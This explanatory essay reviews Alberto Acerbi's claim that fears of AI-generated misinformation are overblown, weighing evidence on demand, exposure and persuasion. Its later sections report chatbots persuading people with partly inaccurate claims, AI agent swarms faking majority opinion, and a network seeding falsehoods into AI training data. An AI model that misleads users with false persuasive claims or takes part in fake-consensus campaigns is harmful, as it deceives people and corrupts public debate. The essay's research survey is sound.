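# Alberto Acerbi's argument that fears of AI-generated misinformation are overblown

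## What Acerbi argues and where he argues it

Alberto Acerbi is an associate professor in the sociology department at the University of Trento, in Italy. He studies cultural evolution, which is how ideas and practices spread and change as people copy, alter and select them, and since 2015 he has applied it to digital media. In *Digital media and cultural evolution*, a short account of his own research, a central claim of Acerbi (2026) is that the media and researchers have both overstated the threat of online misinformation. Chatbots and image generators can now produce a false news story with a matching photograph in seconds, and many people fear that such material will fill the internet. Acerbi's general account implies that this would change little, because most people don't particularly want falsehoods and those who do can already find plenty. However, he has made few direct statements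 about AI and misinformation, and the clearest one supports the opposite conclusion.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request, and a deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, audio clip or video of something that did not happen. Nicole Bizzotto (2026), a communication researcher at the University of Zurich who reviewed Acerbi's latest book, notes that in Italian he writes *disinformazione* where an English-speaking scholar would write "misinformation", because Italian does not mark the difference. His *disinformazione* therefore includes honest mistakes as well as lies.

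### From content biases to technopanics

Researchers in cultural evolution use the term "content bias" for people's tendency to notice, remember and pass on some kinds of content, such as threats or gossip, more than others. For example, a rumour about a dangerous product travels further than a remark about its colour. Acerbi asked whether content biases could explain which false stories do well online. As Bizzotto reports his view, content goes viral because of its emotional pull, which true stories can have too. Acerbi does not think that being false makes a story spread.

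Acerbi sums up humans as "not overly gullible, but generally wary learners", even though content biases might suggest that people will believe anything sufficiently alarming. This view comes from the other half of his theory, which is about how people learn from one another. He reasons that a species so dependent on others for its knowledge would have done badly in evolution if its members had believed whatever anyone told them. He therefore expects people to judge a new claim by its source and by how well it fits what they already think.

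If that is right, the widespread alarm about misinformation needs explaining, and Acerbi has studied it with colleagues. He and Sacha Altay, a misinformation researcher, examined who regards misinformation as a danger. According to Bizzotto's summary of their 2024 paper, the strongest predictor was the third-person effect, the belief that other people are more easily influenced by media than oneself. In a later study of European Commission speeches from 2016 to 2024, Acerbi and his co-authors found that officials described disinformation with metaphors of war and contagion. He objects that such language portrays citizens as vulnerable and narrows the responses that policymakers consider.

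Acerbi developed many of these ideas in an academic book, *Cultural Evolution in the Digital Age* (Oxford University Press, 2019), and wrote *Tecnopanico* (Il Mulino, 2025) for a wider readership. The later book's title is his word for more public alarm about a new technology than the evidence supports. Seven of its eight chapters argue against such alarms, including fears about conspiracy theories, echo chambers and teenagers' mental health. He compares them with older scares, such as the panic that Orson Welles's 1938 radio play *The War of the Worlds* supposedly caused. In the last chapter, on remedies, he worries that campaigns against falsehood may also teach people to distrust accurate information, and he would put more effort into raising trust in reliable sources.

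Andrea Rubin (2025), who reviewed the book for an Italian philosophy journal, found it convincing on the whole but thought Acerbi too categorical in places. He also judged the practical proposals much weaker than the diagnosis. He noted that the book awkwardly plays down the power of the media while blaming traditional media for spreading panic.

The English edition of Acerbi's book, *Technopanic*, came out in May 2026. Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist whose *Not Born Yesterday* defends a similar view of human gullibility, endorsed it.

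### What he has said about AI

Acerbi's main research on AI concerns the slant of what chatbots write. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments* (2023), he and Joseph Stubbersfield, a psychologist at the University of Winchester, adapted the transmission chain, a laboratory version of the telephone game that psychologists use on people. One participant reads a story and retells it, the next retells that version, and the researchers record which details survive. Acerbi and Stubbersfield replaced the participants with ChatGPT. They asked it to shorten a story, then fed each shortened version back with the same request, for three steps. They ran each chain five times, with material from five earlier experiments on humans.

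ChatGPT showed the same preferences as people in all five experiments. In a story about a girl flying to Australia, unpleasant details (a neighbour with a nasty cold) survived better than pleasant ones (a move to business class). When an event was ambiguous, such as a man taking an old woman's bag, the model mostly chose the negative reading and made him a thief. It also favoured gossip and other social information, details that fit gender stereotypes, and, in stories modelled on creation myths, biological oddities such as hairs turning into spiders. The largest effect was for threats. In summaries of a report on a running shoe, ChatGPT tended to keep the warning that the strap could cause sprained ankles and drop neutral remarks about the shoe. Most of the change came in the first summary, so a single ordinary request is enough to produce the slant.

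Acerbi and Stubbersfield trace these preferences to the training data. The model learned mostly from text written by people, which generations of retelling had already filled with threats, gossip and bad news. They tested only the January 2023 version of one chatbot, which is now several generations old, though they thought it plausible that later models would have the same biases. They wrote that a model summarising scientific articles for journalists may emphasise the appealing parts at the expense of the pertinent ones, "although not necessarily more so than a human editor".

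In September 2023, Stubbersfield and Acerbi took up misinformation in *Human-like content biases in Large Language Models*, their written evidence to a House of Lords committee's inquiry into large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. They argued that a bias towards negative and threatening content probably helps misinformation and conspiracy theories spread online, and that LLMs reproduce this bias in what they write. Such biases "could also contribute to the role of LLMs in the spread of misinformation", they wrote, and are hard to spot because readers share them. They noted that the British government's white paper on AI did not address these biases, and asked regulators to take account of them.

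This is the clearest link Acerbi has drawn between AI and misinformation, and it is a modest warning. The experiments measured what a chatbot keeps in a summary, not whether anyone believed or shared the result. The worry is that a chatbot's everyday output may drift towards what people already find gripping, not that forgers will use it to mass-produce fake news.

Acerbi repeated the point in December 2023, in an interview that covered the experiments but not misinformation (Dolan, 2023, *OpenAI's ChatGPT exhibits a surprisingly human-like transmission chain bias*). He said that ChatGPT's answers, summaries and rewritings "are not neutral", but that a bias is not bad in itself. He would want a chatbot that gave him daily climbing advice to emphasise storms, but he would not want one that summarised the news to exaggerate threats.

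*Tecnopanico*, published in March 2025, would have been the natural place for Acerbi to apply his views on misinformation to AI. Bizzotto observes that the book does not address deepfakes or other visual misinformation. She would also have liked some discussion of falsehoods tailored to a particular audience, for instance in online health communities, but finds both omissions understandable in so short a book. The English edition, *Technopanic*, has 191 pages and the Italian has 192, which leaves little room for a new chapter on the subject. The publisher describes the English edition as a sceptical look at claims about misinformation, conspiracy theories, polarisation and online manipulation, and does not mention AI or deepfakes.

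Acerbi also comments on current research in a free weekly Italian newsletter, *Cinque link a settimana* ("Five links a week"), which had reached 141 issues by Reletter's count. He announces the issues on Bluesky. On 18 October 2025 he recommended a new report on online *disinformazione* and told long-standing readers that "none of this should strike you as new". Two weeks later he teased journalists and academics for constantly worrying about information overload, joking that it would be strange if people liked having access to more information. Both remarks are about the internet in general. His Bluesky posts about AI that autumn were about education. On 8 November 2025 he suggested that universities might need a "barbell strategy", fully embracing AI at one end and teaching the fundamentals without it at the other.

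His research summary of 2 November 2026 also discusses misinformation and AI separately, without connecting them. In one paragraph he explains why he thinks the threat of misinformation is overstated. In another he describes AI as something for researchers in cultural evolution to investigate, giving the ChatGPT experiments as an example and mentioning newer work on how culture changes in populations of AI agents.

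### The argument in five steps

The case that AI will not greatly worsen misinformation is therefore partly a reconstruction. It takes Acerbi's general account, adds a premise about what generative AI does, and draws the consequence. Two terms from economics help to state it. The supply of misinformation is the amount of false or misleading content available, which depends partly on what it costs to make. The demand for misinformation is people's readiness to seek out, accept and share such content, usually because it fits what they already believe or want to say. The argument then runs:

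1. Falsehoods are already plentiful and cheap, yet most people consume few of them.
2. The people who do consume them mostly want them.
3. People are hard to persuade.
4. Generative AI mainly lowers the cost of producing falsehoods.
5. Generative AI will therefore not greatly worsen misinformation.

Steps 1 to 3 restate what Acerbi says about misinformation in general. In *Tecnopanico* he says that misinformation is a very small part of what circulates online, and Rubin adds that the Italian communications regulator put it at about 1% of news. Acerbi also points out that falsehoods were easy to produce before the internet. His example is the American "yellow press" of around 1900, whose newspapers competed for readers with exaggerated stories and invented interviews.

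In the key sentence for the second step, which Rubin quotes from the book, Acerbi writes that false beliefs succeed more because "they align with our prior intuitions" than through propaganda and social persuasion. Suppose an acquaintance dislikes immigration and reads a newspaper hostile to immigrants. Acerbi thinks it usually more plausible that the acquaintance chose the paper to suit an existing opinion, whereas most people would say the paper shaped the opinion. He likewise treats misinformation as a symptom of needs and social problems that exist without it.

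Step 3 concerns people who come across a false story without looking for it. If such stories easily changed minds, the low demand for them would be little comfort. Acerbi thinks they don't, because of wary learning: people usually discount an unwelcome claim from an unfamiliar source.

Acerbi has not argued for step 4 in his research on AI or in his evidence to the Lords. It comes from colleagues, above all from a 2023 paper by Felix Simon, Altay and Mercier. Acerbi has written with Altay, and Mercier praises his book. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* puts the point most briefly, saying that fears of an AI-driven rise in misinformation focus on supply and overlook demand. The step depends heavily on the word "mainly", because generative AI would do more than cut costs if it also made falsehoods more convincing or tailored them to each reader. The warning that Acerbi and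 Stubbersfield gave the Lords is relevant here, since a model biased towards threatening content might produce falsehoods that are more appealing as well as cheaper. Their remark about the human editor limits this worry, because human writers of false stories have the same bias.

Step 5 follows if demand is what limits how much misinformation people consume. If people can already find more falsehoods than they want to read, most of a further million will go unread. This conclusion is about the overall scale of the problem. A deepfake could still ruin one person's reputation, or a fraud empty one person's bank account, and someone who accepts all five steps can still want laws against both.

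In the 2026 summary, Acerbi complicates his earlier argument by writing that nobody can understand social media by looking only at the biases of those who receive content. He now argues that success online also depends on how well a post serves the person who makes it, who may want to manage a reputation, build a coalition or signal an identity. Someone who posts a false story about a rival party may want to show friends which side he is on, and may not much care whether any opponent believes it. A tool that makes such posts effortless could be useful to him even if public demand for falsehoods never grows.

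## Does demand limit the spread of misinformation?

The first three steps of the argument are that falsehoods are plentiful but little read, that the people who read them mostly want them, and that people are hard to persuade. All three depend on demand, meaning how much false or misleading content a person would take up if it were free and unlimited. People take up such content in three ways. Some seek it out, for instance by going straight to a conspiracy website. Some accept an appealing false claim that they happen to come across. And some share false stories for social ends, such as making friends laugh or showing loyalty to a party, whether or not they believe them.

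More misinformation would make little difference to people who look for it, since they already have plenty. For people who only come across it by chance, the effect depends on how often they see it and how often they then believe it. Sharing connects the two groups, since anyone who posts a false story exposes others who weren't looking for it.

Suppose that 1,000 news items are available, 50 of them false, and a woman reads 100. If her reading follows supply, about 5 of the items she reads will be false. If AI then adds 450 false items, 500 of the 1,450 available will be false, and about 34 of her 100 will be too. But if she picks stories by source and topic, and wants only five of the false ones, she will still read 5 and leave the new ones unread. Real readers lie somewhere in between, because search engines and social media feeds choose part of what they see. Acerbi's argument holds only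 if they are much closer to 5 than to 34.

### Wary learners and attractive falsehoods

Wary learning would give people some protection even if they encountered more falsehoods. Much of the evidence for it comes from experiments in which participants judge whether news stories are accurate. From these experiments, Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) estimated in *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?* that people accept about 60% of true news and 30% of fake news. So people can tell the two apart, but not very well. They reject the other 40% of true news, an error that Acerbi and his colleagues think has received too little attention.

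Such experiments measure whether someone believes a story, which is a weaker effect than changing a settled opinion. In *The cultural ecology of social media*, Acerbi (2026) writes that propaganda rarely changes people's minds, and that a convincing argument from someone they trust is more likely to do so.

However, people are warier of some ideas than others. In Cognition and Culture's *Truth is not always the point*, a contributor to an online book club on Acerbi's 2019 book accepted his conclusion but wondered how people switch from being wary learners to being "overly generous" towards ideas that suit their values. Part of the answer is that wary learners test ideas partly against what they already believe, so a falsehood that fits those beliefs passes that test easily. Wary learning therefore protects people least where their existing beliefs are wrong.

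Acerbi starts from content biases to explain why some falsehoods do well. For *Cognitive attraction and online misinformation* (2019), he took ten prominent articles from each of 26 websites that Snopes or BuzzFeed had listed as publishers of hoaxes and fake news. He coded all 260 for features that earlier research had linked to successful stories, and four other coders checked samples. The tone was negative in 49% of the articles and positive in 9%. Half contained gossip or other striking social dealings, 48% featured celebrities (mostly politicians), 28% described threats, 17% sex and 15% something disgusting. At least one of the features he coded for appeared in 86% of the articles.

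Acerbi concluded that at least some misinformation is "very high-quality information", if quality means psychological appeal instead of truth. One fake news story from 2017, *Morgue employee cremated by mistake while taking a nap*, drew more than a million likes, shares and comments on Facebook. Acerbi used its headline as the title of a blog post in which he likened online fake news more to memes and urban legends than to propaganda. Only 40% of the articles in his sample were about politics.

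This account suggests that demand may not be fixed. If writers who ignore the facts can make a story more gripping than the truth, better falsehoods could create new demand. The 2019 study can't show whether they do, because Acerbi had no true articles for comparison and did not test whether the features made an article popular. He has since come to think that false stories have only a small advantage. In the 2026 article, he argues that reliable and unreliable outlets compete for the same attention and so publish stories with much the same features, though he cites one study of American television in which less accurate broadcasters were also more negative. If true news is about as gripping as false news, an attractive falsehood has to compete with many true stories that are about as attractive.

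### How much misinformation people see

The estimates that Acerbi, Altay and Mercier collected from several countries show small amounts of misinformation. Most of them count visits to, or shares from, websites that regularly publish false, low-quality or extremely partisan news.

| Country | Share of online news | Share of wider media use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 0.7% to 6% | 0.15% of all media use |
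| France | 4% to 5% | 0.16% of time online |
| Germany | about 1% | no estimate |
| United Kingdom | 0.1% | no estimate |

The shares in the last column are so low partly because people spend little time on news of any kind. Altay, Berriche and Acerbi report in *Misinformation on Misinformation* that news makes up 14% of Americans' media use and 3% of the time French people spend online. They also warn against citing large numbers without context. By one estimate, visits to untrustworthy American websites grew by 70% between 2019 and 2020, against 47% for trustworthy ones. But the untrustworthy sites gained 30 million views between March 2019 and March 2020, while the trustworthy ones gained 2 billion.

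Exposure is also very uneven. In the French study, 61% of participants visited no unreliable source in 30 days, and American research found that a small minority accounts for most of the misinformation that people read and share. This supports the second step of the argument, because if reading followed supply, most people would see a little misinformation. Recommendation algorithms could also produce this pattern by showing a few people more and more of it, but a YouTube experiment that Acerbi cites suggests that users' own choices are responsible. Bots that followed only the site's recommendations ended up watching videos that were less partisan than those watched by bots that followed real users' histories. However, the experiment concerned partisan content, which need not be false.

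Low exposure to misinformation is weaker evidence of low demand than it seems, because platforms remove some false content and show some of it to fewer people. Acerbi and colleagues themselves describe today's low levels as the outcome of efforts to fight misinformation. If platforms gave up those efforts, exposure might rise even if demand stayed the same. The estimates of exposure also leave out personal posts, group chats and memes.

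All of these figures come from rich Western countries, and the researchers who collected them acknowledge that poorer countries may differ. Rubin makes the same objection to *Tecnopanico*, which he considers so closely tied to the West that its conclusions may not apply to other societies. *Misinformed about misinformation* notes that researchers across the field have concentrated on elections and voting, often in Western, English-speaking countries.

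### Fighting falsehood or building trust

Acerbi, Altay and Mercier used the exposure figures in a computer simulation. It had 1,000 simulated people, a few of whom saw a lot of news while most saw little. Each person accepted or rejected each item, and the simulation then scored the whole population. On average the score works out as

score = 100 × [(1 − m) × r − m × f]

where m is the share of news that is misinformation, r is the chance that a person accepts a reliable item, and f is the chance that a person accepts a false one. The starting values were m = 0.05, r = 0.6 and f = 0.3, which give a score of 55.5.

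Eliminating all belief in misinformation (f = 0) raises the score only to 57. By the formula, people would need to accept 1.6 percentage points more of the reliable news to achieve the same gain. One point was enough in the simulation, probably because the simulation drew each person's chance of accepting an item from a bell curve cut off at zero, so people still accepted about 8% of falsehoods when the setting was zero. The difference hardly affects the conclusion. Even when the researchers assumed that people believed 90% of misinformation, accepting four points more of the reliable news raised the score as much as eliminating that belief.

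The researchers also tested versions of their model in which misinformation increased its own spread. In one, accepting a falsehood made a person more likely to reject reliable news, and in another it made falsehoods more common. Misinformation came to dominate only if its effect on its own spread was about a hundred times stronger than the equivalent effect for reliable news. The researchers call this highly unrealistic, but they chose the strengths of these effects rather than measuring them.

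The simulation does not test whether demand limits exposure, because it takes the share of misinformation as given, at no more than 10% in the main comparison. If the share rose to the 34% of the invented example, matching the benefit of eliminating false belief would take about 16 points of extra trust, not one or two. The simulation also counts every item equally, although one falsehood about a medicine may do more harm than a hundred about celebrities. The researchers answer that a reliable item could counter each dangerous falsehood and would be just as valuable, but this is true only if the correction reaches the people who believed the falsehood.

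They also did not compare the cost of the two approaches. Some experiments have raised trust, for example by adding a box to a news story that explains who reported it and how. Labels that rate the credibility of news sources have had inconsistent effects, and often none. Rubin notes that Acerbi soon concedes that raising trust is hard in practice. Rubin is also unimpressed by the book's closing advice to use social media thoughtfully and with common sense.

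### Who worries, and what worry does

In *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible* (2023), Altay and Acerbi asked about 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States how dangerous misinformation is, and how well they themselves, their friends and family, and people in general could spot it. About 77% thought people in general were more vulnerable to it than they themselves were. The larger this gap, the more dangerous a participant tended to think misinformation was, with correlations of 0.28 in Britain and 0.30 in the United States (1 would be a perfect match). Low ratings of people in general mattered most, while ratings of friends and family made no significant difference. In a second pair of surveys of the same size, the more worried participants were also more willing to like and share alarming headlines about misinformation.

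These correlations are modest. The third-person effect and the study's four other attitudes together explained only about 10% of the differences in worry. The result also doesn't show that the worriers are wrong, because some people who think they are harder to fool than average are right, as Altay and Acerbi acknowledge, and the surveys did not measure how much misinformation anyone sees or believes. The surveys help to explain the alarm, but they are not evidence that demand for misinformation is limited.

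Altay and Acerbi also argue that alarm about misinformation is harmful. They cite an experiment in which people who had seen politicians and other prominent figures discussing fake news trusted the media less and were less likely to believe true news. In another, alarming accounts of deepfakes made people doubt real videos as well as fake ones. By the simulation's formula, a loss of two points of trust in reliable news would outweigh the benefit of ending all belief in misinformation. Altay and Acerbi expect much of the harm to arise because alarm makes people think misinformation is more common, but they say this effect remains unproven for everyday alarm.

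### Misleading news from reputable outlets

Most of the exposure figures count only notorious websites, but a reputable newspaper can mislead too. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) measured how much this matters, reasoning that content does large-scale harm only if it is both persuasive and widely seen. In experiments with 18,725 participants, they showed people headlines from 130 stories about COVID-19 vaccines and asked whether they intended to get vaccinated. They then used crowd ratings and machine learning to predict the effect of all 13,206 vaccine-related links that were popular on Facebook in early 2021, and multiplied each predicted effect by the link's number of views.

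Links that fact-checkers flagged as false were the most persuasive per view, but they received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3%. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on the vaccines had a far greater total effect. According to CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, the researchers estimated that these stories lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points per American Facebook user, against 0.05 points for flagged falsehoods, a 46-fold difference. The most viewed was a *Chicago Tribune* story whose headline reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after his vaccination. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but many people probably saw only the headline. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the story had 54.9 million views, more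 than six times as many as all the flagged links together.

This result partly supports Acerbi. It confirms that outright falsehoods reach few people, and it fits his and his colleagues' long-held view that researchers pay too much attention to social media and too little to television and newspapers. But if his broad term *disinformazione* includes misleading headlines from respected newspapers, misinformation is no longer a tiny part of the news. The study also counts against the idea that demand protects people. People can see such a headline in a feed without wanting misinformation, and wary learners have good reason to trust a well-known newspaper. However, the researchers used surveys to project the effect on people's intentions to get vaccinated, so the effect on actual vaccinations may have been smaller.

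### Symptom or cause

In *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2024) argue against the sceptics that misinformation is not rare under a reasonably broad definition, and that it does change important beliefs and behaviour.

In *Misinformation is a symptom*, Altay and Mercier (2026) reply that they don't want to ignore misinformation either. They accept that it shapes the form a false belief takes, such as the idea that vaccines cause autism. But they think deeper problems, such as polarisation and widespread mistrust, explain both why people believe the falsehood and why they refuse the vaccine. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026) answer in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause* that influence runs in both directions and that a full account must include indirect effects. Some of the same researchers had already called the choice between symptom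 and cause a false dichotomy in *Thinking clearly about misinformation* (2024).

A hypothetical mother who distrusts health officials refuses a vaccine after reading that it causes autism. If Altay and Mercier are right, she would probably have refused anyway and given another reason. If Tay and colleagues are right, the story may have led her to refuse, and it may have deepened her distrust and made her more likely to believe the next one. To tell which is right, we would need to know what she would have done if she hadn't read the story, which is very hard to find out without an experiment. The vaccine headline experiment provides some of this evidence, because the researchers assigned headlines at random and the headlines changed people's intentions. This makes it hard to argue that misinformation is only a symptom, and Rubin finds Acerbi too categorical on this point.

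Acerbi's argument about AI can hold even if misinformation does some direct harm, provided that a larger supply would not add much to it. Indirect effects are a bigger problem for the argument. If falsehoods make people more distrustful, and distrust makes them want more falsehoods, then demand will grow with supply, and may no longer limit the spread of misinformation in five years even if it does now.

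### What false content does for the people who post it

Acerbi's latest position is that success online also depends on what a post does for the person who makes it, which changes what "demand" refers to. In *The cultural ecology of social media*, he lists reputation, group loyalty, joining in with a trend and earning money from advertising among the motives. He counts anyone who posts, shares or likes something as a producer. He cites a study of the BBC's website in which the most-read category was accidents and disasters, while the most-shared were social welfare and science and technology. People apparently share what makes them look good, which is often different from what they want to read. He adds that almost all those who share political misinformation are strong partisans who already hold the views in question.

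This revision strengthens the third step of the argument. If most people who post false stories do so to impress their allies, wide circulation is poor evidence that anyone has changed their mind. The revision also weakens the second step, because the number of falsehoods in circulation depends on how many people find them useful to post as well as how many want to read them. Acerbi still thinks that content must be "appealing enough to be picked up", so audiences keep some control over how far a post travels. But someone who wants to impress fifty friends with a false story can succeed even if the story makes up only a small share of the nation's media use.

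Acerbi would therefore change the incentives for posting, for example by making a history of inaccurate posts hurt a user's reputation more. He doubts that platforms would do this without outside pressure, because they profit from engagement.

Ecker, Spearing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misinformation as strategy* that some misinformation is meant to wear down shared standards of truth and leave people uncertain and distrustful. Someone with that aim doesn't need the public to want or believe any particular story. Wary learning offers little defence, since such a campaign aims to make people more wary in general. If trust in reliable news matters as much as Acerbi's simulation suggests, the campaign could do real damage even if hardly anyone believed its stories.

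## What generative AI changes: quantity, quality and personalisation

Step 4 of the argument is that generative AI mainly makes falsehoods easier to produce. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) defended this view in *Misinformation reloaded?*, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. They judged three fears overblown: that AI would produce more misinformation, make it more convincing, and tailor it to each person.

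The paper by Simon, Altay and Mercier draws on Acerbi's work. It cites the 2022 article he wrote with Altay and Mercier as evidence that people consume little misinformation, and his surveys with Altay to help explain the alarm about it. Acerbi focuses on what makes a story attractive, whereas Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that the particular story hardly matters as long as it supports the right narrative, and that the people who want misinformation stand out for their strong partisanship or low trust in institutions. They also set aside a fourth fear, that chatbots will mislead people by accident, because they saw no clear route from such mistakes to a serious risk for society. Acerbi's own warning, about the slant of ordinary chatbot summaries, is closer to this fear than to the other three.

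### More misinformation

Producing more misinformation increases consumption only if falsehoods are scarce or if people want some that they can't find. Simon, Altay and Mercier think neither is true. Falsehoods are already plentiful and easy to produce, as Acerbi also holds, and attention is finite, so a new one has to displace something else. They point out that conspiracy theories are about equally easy to find online everywhere but are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that demand explains the difference in popularity.

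Normal Tech's *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?* argues that AI gives bad actors "a cost reduction, not new capabilities", because the hard part of disinformation has always been distributing it.

DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet, later provided a test. Until September 2023 its operators mostly copied articles from sites such as RT, the Russian state broadcaster, with few changes. On 20 September they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles, and accidentally published some of the model's notes about its instructions. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) examined the 22,889 articles the site posted between April and November. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level, even excluding a quiet spell just before the switch. The site also covered a wider range of topics, since the model could give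 a mainstream article the slant the operators wanted. The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the switch. Readers found the two sets about equally persuasive and the site equally credible.

So the operators got more output with no measurable loss of quality, much as step 4 predicts. Wack and colleagues could not rule out other changes at the site, and they did not measure how many people read it. An analyst told CyberScoop that posts from Doppelganger, another Russian campaign that also appeared to use AI, were getting at most "a handful or so of views".

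However, most of DC Weekly's articles may not have needed readers. The site's purpose was to pass off more than a dozen invented stories as news. One of them, that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress. The other articles were probably there to make the site look like a real newspaper. The site had previously used copied articles for this, so AI made it more convincing but wasn't essential. But the case shows that a larger supply of articles can help misinformation pass as news even when public demand for them is low.

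In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe a more ambitious kind of influence operation. They first acknowledge evidence that supports the sceptics. When Russia's Internet Research Agency tried to influence Americans on Twitter in 2016, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. They think AI could remove some of the limits of that operation, which depended on human staff. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. One operator could run thousands of these agents, which could join a community and like and echo one another's posts until a fringe opinion looked like the majority view.

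This directly challenges the idea that demand limits supply, because a swarm would influence demand itself. People judge what to believe, and what they can safely say, partly by what others around them seem to think. Wary learning is a weak defence, since agreement among many independent people is normally a good reason to take a claim seriously. If people post to impress their own group, as Acerbi has recently argued, the problem is worse, because a fake group could change which posts win approval. Repetition may also help a swarm persuade people. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes the "illusory truth effect", the tendency to find a claim truer after seeing it several times. Campaigns already exploit this effect by pasting the same message everywhere, and AI could reword every copy.

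Schroeder and colleagues call these harms "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms rank and moderate posts. They do not measure a swarm's effect on opinion, and a swarm would still have to reach people outside the small group that saw the 2016 operation's posts. They report one tactic that already seems to be in use, in which the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies' web crawlers will collect them as training data. If that works, chatbots will spread the falsehoods to people who never visit the websites.

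### More convincing misinformation

On quality, Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that forgers could already make their work look more reliable, for instance with Photoshop, and often don't bother. Polish can even make a post less convincing if it is supposed to look like an ordinary person's snapshot. Most people see so little misinformation that they would not notice if it improved. AI can also help honest journalists. They calculate that the gain in appeal would have to be 20 to 100 times larger for misinformation than for reliable news for misinformation to benefit more overall. The range assumes that 1% to 5% of news is false, which means there are roughly 20 to 100 reliable items for every false one.

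Outweighing reliable news is a very demanding test. Misinformation could do considerably more harm than it does now and still fall far short of it. The calculation also depends on misinformation staying rare, which is part of what the argument is meant to establish.

They also discuss the "liar's dividend", the chance for a guilty politician to dismiss real evidence as fake. They accept that the tactic sometimes works, but note that Donald Trump had already questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape by 2017. In their view, whether such a denial succeeds depends more on partisanship and trust than on technology.

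Early experiments showed that AI could write competent propaganda. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) compared articles written by GPT-3 with articles by foreign propagandists. When a person edited the instructions or picked the best results, GPT-3's articles were in some conditions as persuasive as the propagandists' own.

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium, has since pooled 60 results from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026), in more recent studies people find AI-written misinformation more accurate and credible, but have grown more sceptical of deepfakes and other false images. Valenzuela and Herasimenka, who both work with the panel, go further in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text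 Falsehoods* (2026), writing that people now often find false AI text more credible than true information.

The finding about images fits the sceptics' expectation that people and institutions would adapt, although not everyone has. In March 2026 a former French ambassador to Israel shared a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv. But people learned to distrust AI images partly because early ones had visible faults, such as hands with seven fingers, which false text doesn't have. If readers can't tell AI falsehoods from the truth, they will accept more than the roughly 30% of fake news they accepted in earlier experiments, and wary learning will protect them less.

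These studies tested text that researchers showed to people, so they do not measure how much of it people would otherwise encounter. Valenzuela and Herasimenka acknowledge that most of the experiments took place in controlled conditions, and overwhelmingly in the United States and Western Europe. They recommend giving people a short explanation of how AI systems work and make mistakes before they see misleading content. Such explanations reduced the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Acerbi worries that such campaigns also breed distrust of accurate information, so it would be useful to know how the same explanations affect the credibility of true text.

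### Tailored messages and persuasive chatbots

Simon, Altay and Mercier gave two main replies to the fear of personalised misinformation. First, generative AI does not make it cheaper to reach a chosen person, which they considered the real bottleneck. Second, tailoring a political message to its reader had so far produced small and unreliable gains, because "persuasion is difficult".

They were largely right about personalisation. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 personal data about its readers and found that its messages were not significantly more persuasive than generic ones. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found no clear benefit. The largest test was *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which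 Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that personalisation added 0.43 points on a 100-point scale of agreement.

But generic persuasion by chatbots has proved stronger than the sceptics' argument suggests. Two studies of it appeared in leading journals in December 2025. In one, Hackenburg and colleagues had British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them of a set position. The other, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models could win people over to candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In a follow-up to the first study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared newer models with human persuaders and contacted the participants again months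 later.

| Experiment | Participants | Average shift, in points out of 100 | Effect remaining later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 | 9.4 | 36% to 42% after a month (one model) |
| Lin and colleagues, United States | 2,306 | 2.9 | about a third after six weeks |
| Lin and colleagues, Canada and Poland | several thousand | about 10 | no estimate |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 | 12.9 | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |

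For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

The chatbots persuaded mainly by supplying facts, or what looked like facts. When Lin and colleagues stopped them from using facts and evidence, the persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Telling the model to appeal to the listener's moral values worked less well than just telling it to be persuasive.

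This fits Acerbi's view that people respond to good arguments, but it also shows a weakness in that view, because people respond to bad evidence too. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Instructions that made the models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. A model told to invent evidence was no more persuasive, so lying did not explain the effect. In the experiments by Lin and colleagues, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants felt their partner had made things up (correlation 0.05).

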